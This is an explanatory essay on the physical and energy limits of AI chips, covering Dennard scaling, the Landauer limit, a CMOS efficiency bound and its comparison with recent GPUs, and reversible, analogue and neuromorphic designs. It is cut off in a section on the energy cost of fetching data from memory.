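# Physical and energy limits on AI chips, and whether architecture search can overcome them

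## What limits a chip and what an architecture changes

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, turns an input such as a question or an image into an output by multiplying and adding numbers. Most of those numbers are weights, which developers adjust during training using large amounts of data. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and so does running the trained network, called inference. Specialised chips do almost all of it, chiefly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and rivals such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

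For decades each generation of chips did more arithmetic per second, per joule of electricity and per dollar than the one before. Those gains now come more slowly. Transistors are approaching atomic size, chips spend much of their time and energy fetching numbers, and factories and power supplies cost more. A better neural network design may also help by reaching the same answer with less computation. Whether that can make up for slower progress in chips depends on what limits a chip.

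### How a transistor computes

A transistor is an electrical switch. Current flows from its source terminal to its drain terminal only when a voltage on a third terminal, the gate, creates an electric field that opens the path. Nearly all digital chips use transistors in complementary pairs, an arrangement called CMOS. In the simplest such circuit, one transistor connects the output to the power supply when the input voltage is low, and the other connects the output to ground when the input is high. The output is therefore the opposite of the input, so if high stands for 1 and low for 0, the circuit computes "not". Circuits with a few more transistors compute "and" and "or", and combinations of those circuits add and multiply binary numbers.

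The output wire needs electric charge before its voltage can rise, and its capacitance is the charge it needs per volt. Charging the wire to the supply voltage and later draining it to ground releases about capacitance × voltage² of energy as heat. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that a CMOS circuit uses almost no energy while its output stays the same, because the two transistors of a pair never drive the output together. Earlier circuits drew current all the time, and the move to CMOS in the 1980s cut the power needed for a computation more than thirtyfold.

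Adding up the switching over a whole chip gives a short formula:

power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

A chip's switching power depends on activity (how often its wires change state), frequency (clock ticks per second) and voltage. Voltage matters most because power rises with its square, so cutting voltage by 30% halves the power. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) also includes leakage in the total, which is current that seeps through transistors even when they are off. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit, though today's switches use far more.

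Precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, also affects energy use, because processing shorter numbers switches fewer circuits. The common formats are FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4, with 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits. *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, a January 2026 slide deck by the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy, reproduces older estimates that a 32-bit multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a 16-bit one takes 1.1. Shorter numbers also increase rounding error. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes methods that compress a trained model's weights to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy, although the intermediate results passed between layers are considerably harder to shorten.

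### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. Moore's law is an observation about what manufacturers achieved, not a physical principle, and it concerns only how many transistors fit on a chip at a reasonable cost. If the number doubles while each transistor uses as much energy as before, the chip gives off twice the heat.

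Dennard scaling kept the heat under control. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) showed in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* that a small transistor behaves like a scale model of a larger one if engineers shrink every dimension by some factor, lower the voltages by the same factor, and raise the concentration of impurities in the silicon to match. They tested this with transistors five times smaller than a conventional design, with a gate insulator 200 ångströms thick instead of 1,000. The measured current curves of the two designs were quite similar after rescaling by five.

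The usual shrink per generation was a factor of 1.4. Capacitance falls in proportion to size and voltage enters squared, so each switch then takes 1.4³, or about 2.7, times less energy. Twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often, produce the same heat per square millimetre as before. The arithmetic looks quite different if sizes shrink and the voltage stays put:

| Change per generation (sizes shrink by 1.4) | Voltage falls too (Dennard scaling) | Voltage stays fixed |
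|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2 times more | 2 times more |
| Energy per switch | 2.7 times less | 1.4 times less |
| Heat per unit area, if clocks also speed up by 1.4 | unchanged | 2 times more |

Chips moved from the middle column towards the right-hand one in the mid-2000s because heat makes electrons leak through transistors that are switched off. A transistor that is off is a barrier to electrons, and its threshold voltage measures the height of that barrier. Heat gives electrons a spread of energies, so a few always get over. The spread depends on temperature, not transistor size, and corresponds to about 26 millivolts at room temperature. According to the National Research Council, leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that designers take off the threshold.

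Threshold voltages were once around 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible, and designers could lower them for many generations without a noticeable drawback. But lowering the threshold from 800 to 300 millivolts multiplies leakage by about 100,000. By the 90-nanometre generation, leakage had become a noticeable part of chip power, and designers all but stopped lowering the threshold. They could not keep lowering the supply voltage either, because a transistor is fast only if its supply voltage is well above its threshold.

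Dennard and his co-authors noted this weak point in 1974, writing that the behaviour below threshold "does not scale as desired". Current also began leaking through the insulating layer under the gate once that layer was less than about seven atoms thick. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a blog post, reports that manufacturers redesigned the layer in 2007 with new materials such as hafnium oxide. This let transistors keep shrinking, but clock frequencies stopped rising in the same year.

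Moore's law continued in a weaker form after Dennard scaling ended. Manufacturers still fit more transistors on a chip, though more slowly, and the names of process nodes (7 nm, 3 nm) no longer match the size of any feature on it. Processor designers used the extra transistors to build many units that work in parallel instead of one faster unit. Neural networks suit such chips unusually well because their arithmetic splits easily into parallel pieces.

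### Speed, energy and cost

Under Dennard scaling, speed, energy per result and cost per result improved together. Now a faster chip does not necessarily use less energy or cost less per result, and designers routinely trade speed, energy and cost against one another.

With differences in manufacturing technology factored out, Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times faster than the older i486 but drew 23 times the power, so each instruction took about four times the energy. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) puts the lowest workable supply voltage at around 200 millivolts and estimates that slow circuits near or below the threshold voltage may use 100 times less energy. Finishing a job in the same time would take many more of these slower chips.

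The cost of each result includes a share of the price of the chip and its memory, spread over all the results the chip produces in its lifetime, plus electricity, cooling and the building. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that between 2023 and 2025 the price per unit of bandwidth of the fast memory used in AI chips rose by a factor of 1.35, even as that memory got faster. Which limit matters most depends on the user. A data centre with a fixed electricity supply can produce more only by using less energy per result, while someone waiting for a chatbot to answer will notice speed.

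### Memory and arithmetic

A chip's arithmetic units hold only the few numbers they are working on. The rest are stored in a hierarchy of memories. Registers are right beside the arithmetic units, on-chip memory (SRAM) is somewhat larger and farther away, and most of the data is in separate memory chips (DRAM), which AI processors use in stacks called high-bandwidth memory. Each level holds more than the one before it but takes more time and energy to reach. Fetching a number from DRAM uses far more energy than multiplying it.

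How much this matters depends on how often a chip can reuse the data it fetches. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. A layer that turns 1,000 input numbers into 1,000 output numbers has a weight for every input-output pair, a million in all. Computing the outputs takes a million multiplications and about as many additions, or 2 million FLOP (floating-point operations). In FP16 the weights take up 2 million bytes, so a chip that processes one input at a time does about 1 FLOP for each byte it reads. If it processes 500 inputs together, it reads the weights once and uses them 500 times. Counting the inputs and outputs as well, it moves 4 million bytes for a billion FLOP, or 250 FLOP per byte.

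Engineers estimate the effect with what they call the roofline model:

achievable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte)

Hennessy lists a peak of 2,300 trillion FLOP per second and a memory bandwidth of 7,370 gigabytes per second for Google's seventh-generation TPU, so the chip must do about 312 FLOP for each byte it moves to or from memory to run at full speed. If the weights come from DRAM each time, the layer above would reach about 80% of the peak with 500 inputs at once and 0.3% with one.

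Both situations occur in language models. While a model reads a prompt, the chip processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel, and the arithmetic units stay busy. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and in the simplest case the chip has to load every weight again for each token. When the chip serves many users together, each load of the weights can serve all of them, but the chip still has to fetch separate data for each conversation. The energy a chip uses per FLOP in practice can therefore be much higher than the figure on its data sheet, and it can differ between reading and writing, even for the same model on the same chip.

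### Architectures, and searching for them

A model's architecture specifies how many layers it has, what each one computes, and how they connect. Training then sets the weights, which are not part of the architecture. Nearly all large language models use some version of the transformer, whose layers combine a feed-forward block (plain matrix multiplications) with attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it.

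Architecture search automates part of the design work. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide any such method into a search space (the designs the program may consider), a search strategy (how it picks the next candidate) and a way to estimate how well a candidate will perform. Their simplest search space is a chain, in which each layer takes its input from the layer before.

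Suppose a network is a chain of ten layers, and for each layer the search program can choose one of three operations and one of four widths. That gives 12 options per layer and 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, possible networks. Training each for one hour on a single machine would take about 7 million years. The search must therefore sample a tiny fraction of the networks, and it usually has to estimate their performance using less computation than full training. Researchers can shrink the search space by building in what they already know about good designs, but Elsken and his co-authors warn that this human bias may keep the search from finding anything new.

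### One identity, two questions

Chips and architectures meet in one identity:

results per joule = results per FLOP × FLOP per joule achieved

A result can be anything useful, such as a correct answer, as long as the results being compared are of equal quality. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon propose a similar measure for scientific computing in *Ride the Wave*, "joules per trusted solution". The identity is true by definition because the FLOP cancel. Architecture mainly affects the FLOP per result, while chips mainly affect the joules per FLOP.

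An architecture can also change how many FLOP per joule a chip achieves. Suppose an answer takes a trillion FLOP on a chip that achieves 100 billion FLOP per joule, so it uses 10 joules. A new architecture that halves the FLOP reduces this to 5 joules. If the new architecture also reads memory in an irregular pattern, and the FLOP per joule achieved drop by 30%, the answer uses about 7 joules. Mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many sub-networks, have some of this problem. Hennessy notes that they save more in parameters used than in response time or cost.

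Architecture changes can also raise FLOP per joule. During generation, attention re-reads stored data about every earlier token. Many recent models let several parallel attention units, called heads, share one copy of this data. Patel and Singh put the stored data for 4,000 tokens at 2.1 gigabytes in LLaMA-2 7B, which does not share, and 0.54 gigabytes in LLaMA-3 8B, which does. Sharing hardly changes the arithmetic, but the chip reads less data and so achieves more FLOP per joule.

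Attempts to measure the two factors give quite different splits. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, ran small language models of several generations on chips of several generations and found that accuracy per joule rose 18-fold in 16 months, about 3-fold from better models and 5.9-fold from better chips. Accuracy per watt, measured over two years, rose 3.1-fold from better models but only 1.7-fold from better chips. Newer chips finish each query sooner, and accuracy per watt doesn't count the time saved.

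*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that the energy used by a typical text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant fell 33-fold in a year, with a 23-fold reduction from model improvements and a 1.4-fold reduction from keeping machines busier. Neither study isolates the effect of architecture, because "better models" in the first includes better training, and Google's gains come partly from using smaller models. Gains from different sources can also overlap. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) multiplies modest gains from hardware, serving software and models (1.5 × 2 × 2.5) to get roughly an 8-fold saving, and cautions that multiplying the best figure from each category would overstate what is achievable.

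Two questions follow. The first is whether better architectures can raise results per FLOP fast enough, and for long enough, to make up for slower growth in FLOP per joule. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues asked the same question about computing in general in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), and judged software, algorithms and hardware design the most promising sources of further gains. They expected these gains to be uneven and to show diminishing returns.

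The second question is whether faster hardware makes anything new possible or only runs known computations sooner. Given enough memory and time, a slow chip can carry out any computation that a fast one can. Researchers disagree about how far this settles the question when time and money are limited.

Physics calculations, chip measurements, historical records and industry figures mostly help estimate how much hardware can still improve. Controlled experiments, automated searches and deployed models provide evidence of what architecture can add, though answering that question also requires argument.

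## The least energy a computation can cost

Physics limits how many FLOP a chip can do per joule. Estimates of this limit differ by a factor of tens of thousands, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how the computer works. The highest estimate applies to almost any machine that erases information, and a much lower one applies to chips built like today's.

### The Landauer limit

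In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat a computer must release when it erases a bit. Erasing means forcing a bit that could be either 0 or 1 into a known state, usually 0.

A bit has to be something physical, such as a charge that may or may not be present on a wire. Physicists express uncertainty about its state as entropy, which for equally likely states is k × ln(number of states). Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. An unknown bit has two possible states and therefore an entropy of k ln 2. After erasure it has one possible state and an entropy of zero. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb heat Q, which gives

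Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules and kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules for kT ln 2 in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, but that is the value of kT. The error hardly affects their result, because they take the energy of a working switch from other studies.

The limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can erase bits with less heat. But a refrigerator has to pump that heat up to room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to remove one joule from a device at 4.2 kelvin, and with that work included, the minimum total energy is exactly the room-temperature limit.

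In 2026, physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem estimated that a vortex of current in a superconductor could store a bit that takes about five times the Landauer limit to erase at 4.2 kelvin. According to TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, the team measured the losses of a vortex moving back and forth and used simulations to estimate the energy of an erasure, which they didn't measure directly, and one of the three peer reviewers opposed publication. Even if the estimate is right, erasing the bit would take about five times the room-temperature limit once ideal cooling is included, and real refrigerators use considerably more energy than ideal ones.

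A switch that worked right at the limit would also be useless, because heat would keep flipping it. The chance that a random thermal kick carries a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). For a barrier of kT ln 2, that chance is one half. For 40 kT it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, but a chip with 80 billion transistors, a tenth of them switching 1.8 billion times a second, would still make about 60 errors every second.

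When each switch uses 100 kT, or about 0.4 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules), thermal noise causes practically no errors. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) take this as the minimum for logic that must give the same answer every time. They calculate that one of today's best transistors uses 30 to 50 attojoules per switch, around 100 times that minimum.

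### A bound for CMOS chips

A FLOP takes many switches, and the wires between them need charging too. Ho and colleagues estimated the best efficiency that chips working on present principles could reach by adding these two costs:

energy per FLOP = switch energy × switches + wire capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²

The estimate uses FP4, the common format that uses the least energy, because the aim is an upper bound. Each quantity has a range of values that an ideal future chip might reach. The geometric midpoints in the last column are the square root of lowest × highest.

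| Quantity | Lowest | Highest | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F |
| Wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Wires per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | 0.245 V |

The range for energy per switch is based on 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit, to allow for reliability, and is widened slightly to include other published estimates.

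They estimated the number of switches from a known design for a 4-bit multiplier, which needs 368 transistors, and rounded this down to 300 because engineers can usually save a few by designing the circuit as a whole. Only about 10% of the transistors in a typical chip switch on any clock tick, which gives the low end of 30. The high end allows ten times as many transistors, to cover control circuits, and assumes that all of them switch. The tenfold allowance comes from the H100, one of the best data-centre GPUs of 2023. Even if only a third of its transistors serve FP16 arithmetic, that is still about ten times as many per operation as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

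Each switch has to charge at least one wire, so the two counts are the same. Capacitance per metre has barely changed since 2007. Thinner wires or wider spacing would lower it, but thinner wires have more resistance, which slows signals down, and wider spacing makes the chip bigger. A better insulator than silicon dioxide can lower it by a factor of four at most. Ho and colleagues still allowed for a tenfold improvement, to be optimistic.

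They estimated wire length from the H100's power consumption, which implies about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. (Their text gives 8 × 10¹¹ transistors in this step, but the result requires the chip's true count, 8 × 10¹⁰.) The 240 nanometres is about five times the distance between neighbouring gates on the most advanced chips. An industry roadmap projects that this distance will reach 38 nanometres by 2037, and five times 38 gives the upper end of the range. The lower end assumes transistors only 2.5 nanometres wide, with gates as thin as a single repeating unit of the silicon crystal.

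In theory a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, but at that voltage it conducts only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings. Studies of real circuits find that total energy is lowest at around 0.2 volts, because below that leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. The range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts includes this value, and its upper end is the industry's projection.

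At the midpoints, the two costs come out nearly equal:

switching: 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300 ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J

wires: 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ × 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ × 300 × 0.245² ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J

The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per FLOP, or roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues arrive at about half that, 4.7 × 10¹⁵. They drew random values from every range many times, calculated the efficiency each time and took the geometric mean. Their figure is lower because high and low draws do not cancel out in a sum, where the larger term dominates. For example, if switching uses ten times its midpoint energy and wiring a tenth, the total is about five times higher than with both at their midpoints. Their results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction.

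Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of the calculation because they estimate that a chip with 80 billion modern transistors, whose gates wrap around three sides of the channel, would leak only about 0.01 watts, compared with 520 watts for older flat transistors. This is hard to reconcile with the low end of their voltage range. A chip running at 0.1 volts would need a very low threshold voltage, which raises leakage steeply. It would also run slowly, so more energy would leak during each operation. They agree that low voltages need better treatment, and until then the optimistic part of their distribution probably deserves less weight.

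The bound also applies only to digital chips that represent bits as electric charge, discard that charge after use, and keep memory separate from arithmetic units. It uses wire lengths from inside the arithmetic units, so it does not include the energy needed to fetch numbers from separate memory chips.

### How much room is left

The H100 does about 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² per joule. Ho and colleagues converted a bound of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule to FP16. The size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one. This gives an FP16 bound of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. They read this as a 50% chance that progress will stop after another 207-fold improvement.

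Rubin, two generations after the H100, went into full production in 2026. NVIDIA lists its peak speeds as 4 × 10¹⁵ FP16, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FP8 and 35 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per second. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports two default power settings, 1,800 watts for efficiency and 2,300 watts for speed. Dividing each speed by the two power figures gives a range of efficiencies, although the chip probably runs slightly below its peak speed at 1,800 watts.

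| Precision | Bound (FLOP per joule) | Rubin (FLOP per joule) | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7–2.2 × 10¹² | 130- to 170-fold |
| FP8 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 7.6–9.7 × 10¹² | 120- to 155-fold |
| FP4 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ | 240- to 310-fold |

Rubin has more room to improve in FP4 than in FP16 because it does only about nine times as many FP4 operations as FP16 operations, while the bound assumes it could do 16 times as many. NVIDIA also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per second, but that figure depends on how many zeros the data contains, and Chu and colleagues think it may turn out to be purely marketing.

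In FP16, Rubin is barely more efficient than the best chips of two years earlier. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 2.1 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule for MTIA, Meta's in-house AI chip. Much of Rubin's improvement comes from doing more arithmetic with shorter numbers, which cannot go on for long because halving the length of a 4-bit number twice leaves one bit.

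*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) puts the limit for CMOS much closer to what chips use today, at around 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). It cites Ho and colleagues among its sources, but their bound corresponds to 3.4 femtojoules for FP16 and 0.2 for FP4. Rubin's peak figures already imply about 50 to 65 femtojoules per FP4 operation, so 100 femtojoules cannot be a floor at that precision.

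If energy efficiency keeps improving at the 40% a year that Epoch AI measured, a 130-fold improvement would take about 14 years and a 310-fold improvement about 17. Uncertainty in the bound itself could shift these estimates by roughly five years either way, and physics does not guarantee that the pace will hold.

The calculation doesn't include prices either. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Energy efficiency could therefore stop improving without much immediate effect on the cost of computing. If chips became very cheap, however, the cost of electricity would set a minimum price for computation.

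### Between the CMOS bound and the Landauer limit

Chips that didn't satisfy some of the bound's assumptions could in principle go much further. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publishers call rough, estimates that chips could improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude (roughly three million times) before reaching the Landauer limit.

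Erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought assumes that an FP8 operation erases about ten bits, eight because two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, and the rest to allow for intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. Rubin's FP8 efficiency is close to 10¹³, so that figure is still about right as a starting point.

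At FP8, this ceiling is about 25,000 times higher than the CMOS bound. Four differences account for the gap. Ho and colleagues' midpoint energy per switch is about 60 times the Landauer limit. Their FP8 multiplier would make about 1,200 switches, 120 times Forethought's ten erasures. Wires double the energy, and the random sampling roughly doubles it again. The product of these factors is about 29,000, which differs from 25,000 only because of rounding.

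The assumption of ten erasures is the weakest part of Forethought's estimate. It counts only the information lost between the inputs and the final answer, but an ordinary multiplier also overwrites the output of every gate inside it. To erase only ten bits, the circuit would have to reverse nearly all its intermediate steps instead of erasing their results. So although Forethought calls its figure a limit for non-reversible computing, a chip could approach it only by making most of its logic reversible. If each of the 1,200 switches erased a bit, the remaining room for improvement would shrink to about 4.5 orders of magnitude. If each switch also had to meet the 100 kT reliability floor, it would shrink to a little over two, about what the CMOS bound leaves.

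### Reversible computing

Ordinary chips lose far more energy than the Landauer limit requires because they drain the whole charge on a wire to ground. Frank notes in *Introduction to Reversible Computing* that such operations typically lose about the full energy of the signal, and that thermal noise stops engineers from shrinking the signal indefinitely. Chips could instead return the charge to the power supply and reuse it.

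The circuit has to charge and drain its wires slowly to do this. When a supply jumps straight to full voltage, charging a wire through a transistor loses ½CV², where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, give the loss when the supply instead rises gradually over a time T that is much longer than RC:

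loss = (RC / T) × CV²

Adiabatic charging reduces energy loss by charging a wire slowly. The loss depends on how the charging time T compares with RC, where R is the transistor's resistance and C is the wire's capacitance. RC is roughly the time the wire takes to respond. If T is 100 times RC, the loss falls to 1% of CV², where V is the supply voltage. Doubling T halves the loss.

Recovering charge also requires information about which wires hold it. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper about a design tool for circuits that recover charge, explains that charge can return only along a conducting path, which exists only if the circuit reverses the computation that produced the bit. In ordinary logic, the inputs to that computation have often changed by then, so the circuit can only dump the charge.

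Reversible logic keeps enough information to run each step backwards. The Toffoli gate, a standard example, has three inputs and three outputs and flips the third bit only if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) notes that physics sets no minimum energy for gates like this. However, they need extra wires and leave intermediate results that the circuit must store and later uncompute.

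Running more chips in parallel can offset the speed penalty. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London start-up Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. This is energy per second, since each operation uses half as much energy and the chip does half as many operations. Two chips at half speed can therefore match one at full speed on half the power, although the user has to buy both. Neural networks suit this arrangement because their arithmetic can run in parallel.

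Łukowski and colleagues simulated adiabatic gates in a 16-nanometre manufacturing process. The simplest gate used up to 5.2 times less energy than its conventional equivalent, at a slow 100 megahertz. The reduction was 4.9 times for a small multiplier and only 2.1 times for a 4-bit comparator. Some losses stayed the same however slowly the circuit ran. For example, the transistor that returns charge to the supply shuts off before the voltage reaches zero, so the last part of the charge is lost. Half of the comparator's 22 gates only delayed signals to keep them in step.

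These figures also assume that the conventional gates switch on every clock tick. Adiabatic gates do charge and recover on every tick, but conventional ones often sit idle. If the conventional gates switched only 10% of the time, as in Ho and colleagues' estimate, the adiabatic gates' 5.2-fold advantage would become roughly a twofold disadvantage. *RENESIS* therefore recommends adiabatic circuits for repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy, and matrix multiplication is a good candidate.

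The special power supply uses energy too. The oscillator that Łukowski and colleagues designed drew 835 microwatts at 3 gigahertz before it drove any gates. It kept good timing for up to 256 gates on each of its four outputs, or 1,024 in total. Divided among those gates, its own consumption is about 0.27 femtojoules per gate per cycle, compared with about 0.1 for the simplest gate at its best balance of energy and speed.

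Vaire's Ice River is probably the most complete working chip so far. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder circuit and 1.77 for a simple bank of capacitors, both at 500 megahertz. Simulations had predicted 2.

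Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor as the energy used by the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. A factor of 1.41 therefore means the chip recovered 29% of the energy, which agrees with the Science News figure. Ordinary AI chips improve by about the same factor in a single year on Epoch AI's trend. Ice River uses an older 22-nanometre process. Earley says in eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy* that the company kept the logic simple to concentrate on the power supply, and that its second chip will aim for competitive speed and size.

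US government advisers recommended reversible logic in 1984, and according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* about a dozen research programmes have since made adiabatic CMOS test chips. The paper also reports that a reversible chip draws about as much power as the conventional chip it replaces. The reversible chip saves energy by sending most of that power back, so its wiring still has to carry the full current.

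### In-memory, analogue and neuromorphic chips

The CMOS bound also assumes digital arithmetic and separate memory. In-memory computing does the arithmetic where the weights are stored. A common design is a grid of wires with a programmable resistor at each crossing. The chip stores each weight as the conductance of one resistor and applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. Each resistor passes a current equal to voltage × conductance, and the currents add up along each column. The grid therefore multiplies a matrix by a list of inputs in one step, without fetching any weights.

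This is also analogue computing, because the answer is a continuous current instead of a string of bits. Mamaluy and colleagues argue that its main advantage is that it involves fewer events. A digital multiply-and-add takes thousands of transistor switching events and uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules in logic alone. An analogue cell can do it with a few movements of charge, which they expect to use 1 to 100 femtojoules.

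They describe this as 100 to 10,000 times better than today's systems, but they assume those systems use 10 to 100 picojoules per operation. Rubin's peak figures imply about half a picojoule for FP16, so the advantage over a highly utilised modern GPU would be much smaller. The lower end of the range they give for analogue chips is also similar to Ho and colleagues' bound for digital FP16. Analogue chips might reach that energy sooner than digital ones, but this comparison does not show that they could go much lower.

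Neuromorphic chips are modeled on the brain. Their units send signals only when something happens, in short pulses called spikes, and store their weights nearby. Katti and colleagues cite estimates that the brain's grey matter uses about 1.7 watts for communication and only 0.05 watts for computation, so they consider communication the first place to save energy. Many neuromorphic chips are ordinary digital CMOS, so they save energy by switching less often, but the CMOS limits still apply to each switch.

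Katti and colleagues compare the peak efficiency of several neuromorphic and in-memory chips with that of the H100, which they list at 5.65 trillion operations per second per watt. Intel's Loihi 2 reaches 15 trillion and SpiNNaker2 reaches 6.4 trillion. IBM's HERMES, an analogue in-memory chip, reaches 9.8 trillion in its low-precision mode and 2.5 trillion in its high-precision mode. The operations are not equivalent, and the H100's figure relies on half the numbers being zero. Even so, the best of these chips was less than three times as efficient as the H100, and GPUs have since caught up, with Rubin reaching up to 9.7 trillion operations per second per watt in FP8 and up to 19 trillion in FP4.

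Peak figures may understate the benefit of these designs, since their main purpose is to avoid moving data. But the designs also have serious problems. Their resistors vary from one to the next and drift over time. Converting inputs and outputs between digital and analogue form uses energy. Developers usually have to train the network on GPUs first, and the software is immature. Katti and colleagues expect these chips to appear first in robots and sensors, and think data centres are unlikely to use them alongside GPUs soon.

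Some designs go further and make use of thermal noise. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that the 100 kT floor applies to logic that must be exact, whereas a neural network can tolerate some errors. Live Science's *Tapping into new 'probabilistic computing' paradigm* describes a device from December 2025 that produces random 0s and 1s with adjustable odds. The device uses magnetic components that flip by themselves and avoids the bulky converters that earlier versions needed.

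Extropic and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology claim the largest saving. They say that a computer driven by thermal noise could do certain AI computations with up to 10,000 times less energy. IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reports that they have tested the design only in simulation and that a commercial chip appears to be years away.

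## Where time and energy go inside real chips

The CMOS bound does not include moving data to and from memory, which uses much of a real chip's energy and often takes most of its time.

### The energy cost of fetching a number

Mark Horowitz presented the best-known energy figures in 2014, for chips on a 45 nm process. Reading 64 bits from DRAM took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules. Ho and colleagues collected newer estimates in 2023. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists energies for NVIDIA's A100, a 7 nm GPU, obtained from small test programs that each exercise one part of the chip. The table converts all three sets to picojoules per 16-bit number.

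| Picojoules per 16-bit number | 45 nm chip (Horowitz) | 2023 estimates (Ho and colleagues) | A100 (Karfakis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Reading small on-chip memory | 2.5 | – | 25 |
| Reading large on-chip memory | 25 | – | 75 |
| Crossing the chip | – | 9.6 | – |
| Reading off-chip memory (DRAM) | 325–650 | 80 | 210 |
| DRAM read ÷ arithmetic | 300–600 | 530 | 300 |

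In the middle column, a DRAM read uses about 5 picojoules per bit, so fetching a 16-bit weight takes 80 picojoules. An FP16 operation uses about 0.15 picojoules, roughly 1/500 as much. Each input requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the chip has to use a fetched weight for about 270 inputs before the arithmetic uses as much energy as the fetch.

The absolute energies differ a lot between columns, but in all of them a DRAM read uses 300 to 600 times as much energy as an operation. On the A100, most of the DRAM read energy is overhead on the GPU itself. Karfakis and colleagues attribute 8.5 of the 13.1 picojoules per bit to that overhead and 4.6 to the memory.

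They estimate the energy of a whole workload by counting its operations and the bytes that pass through each level of memory:

energy = sum of (amount of each activity × its energy cost) + idle power × time

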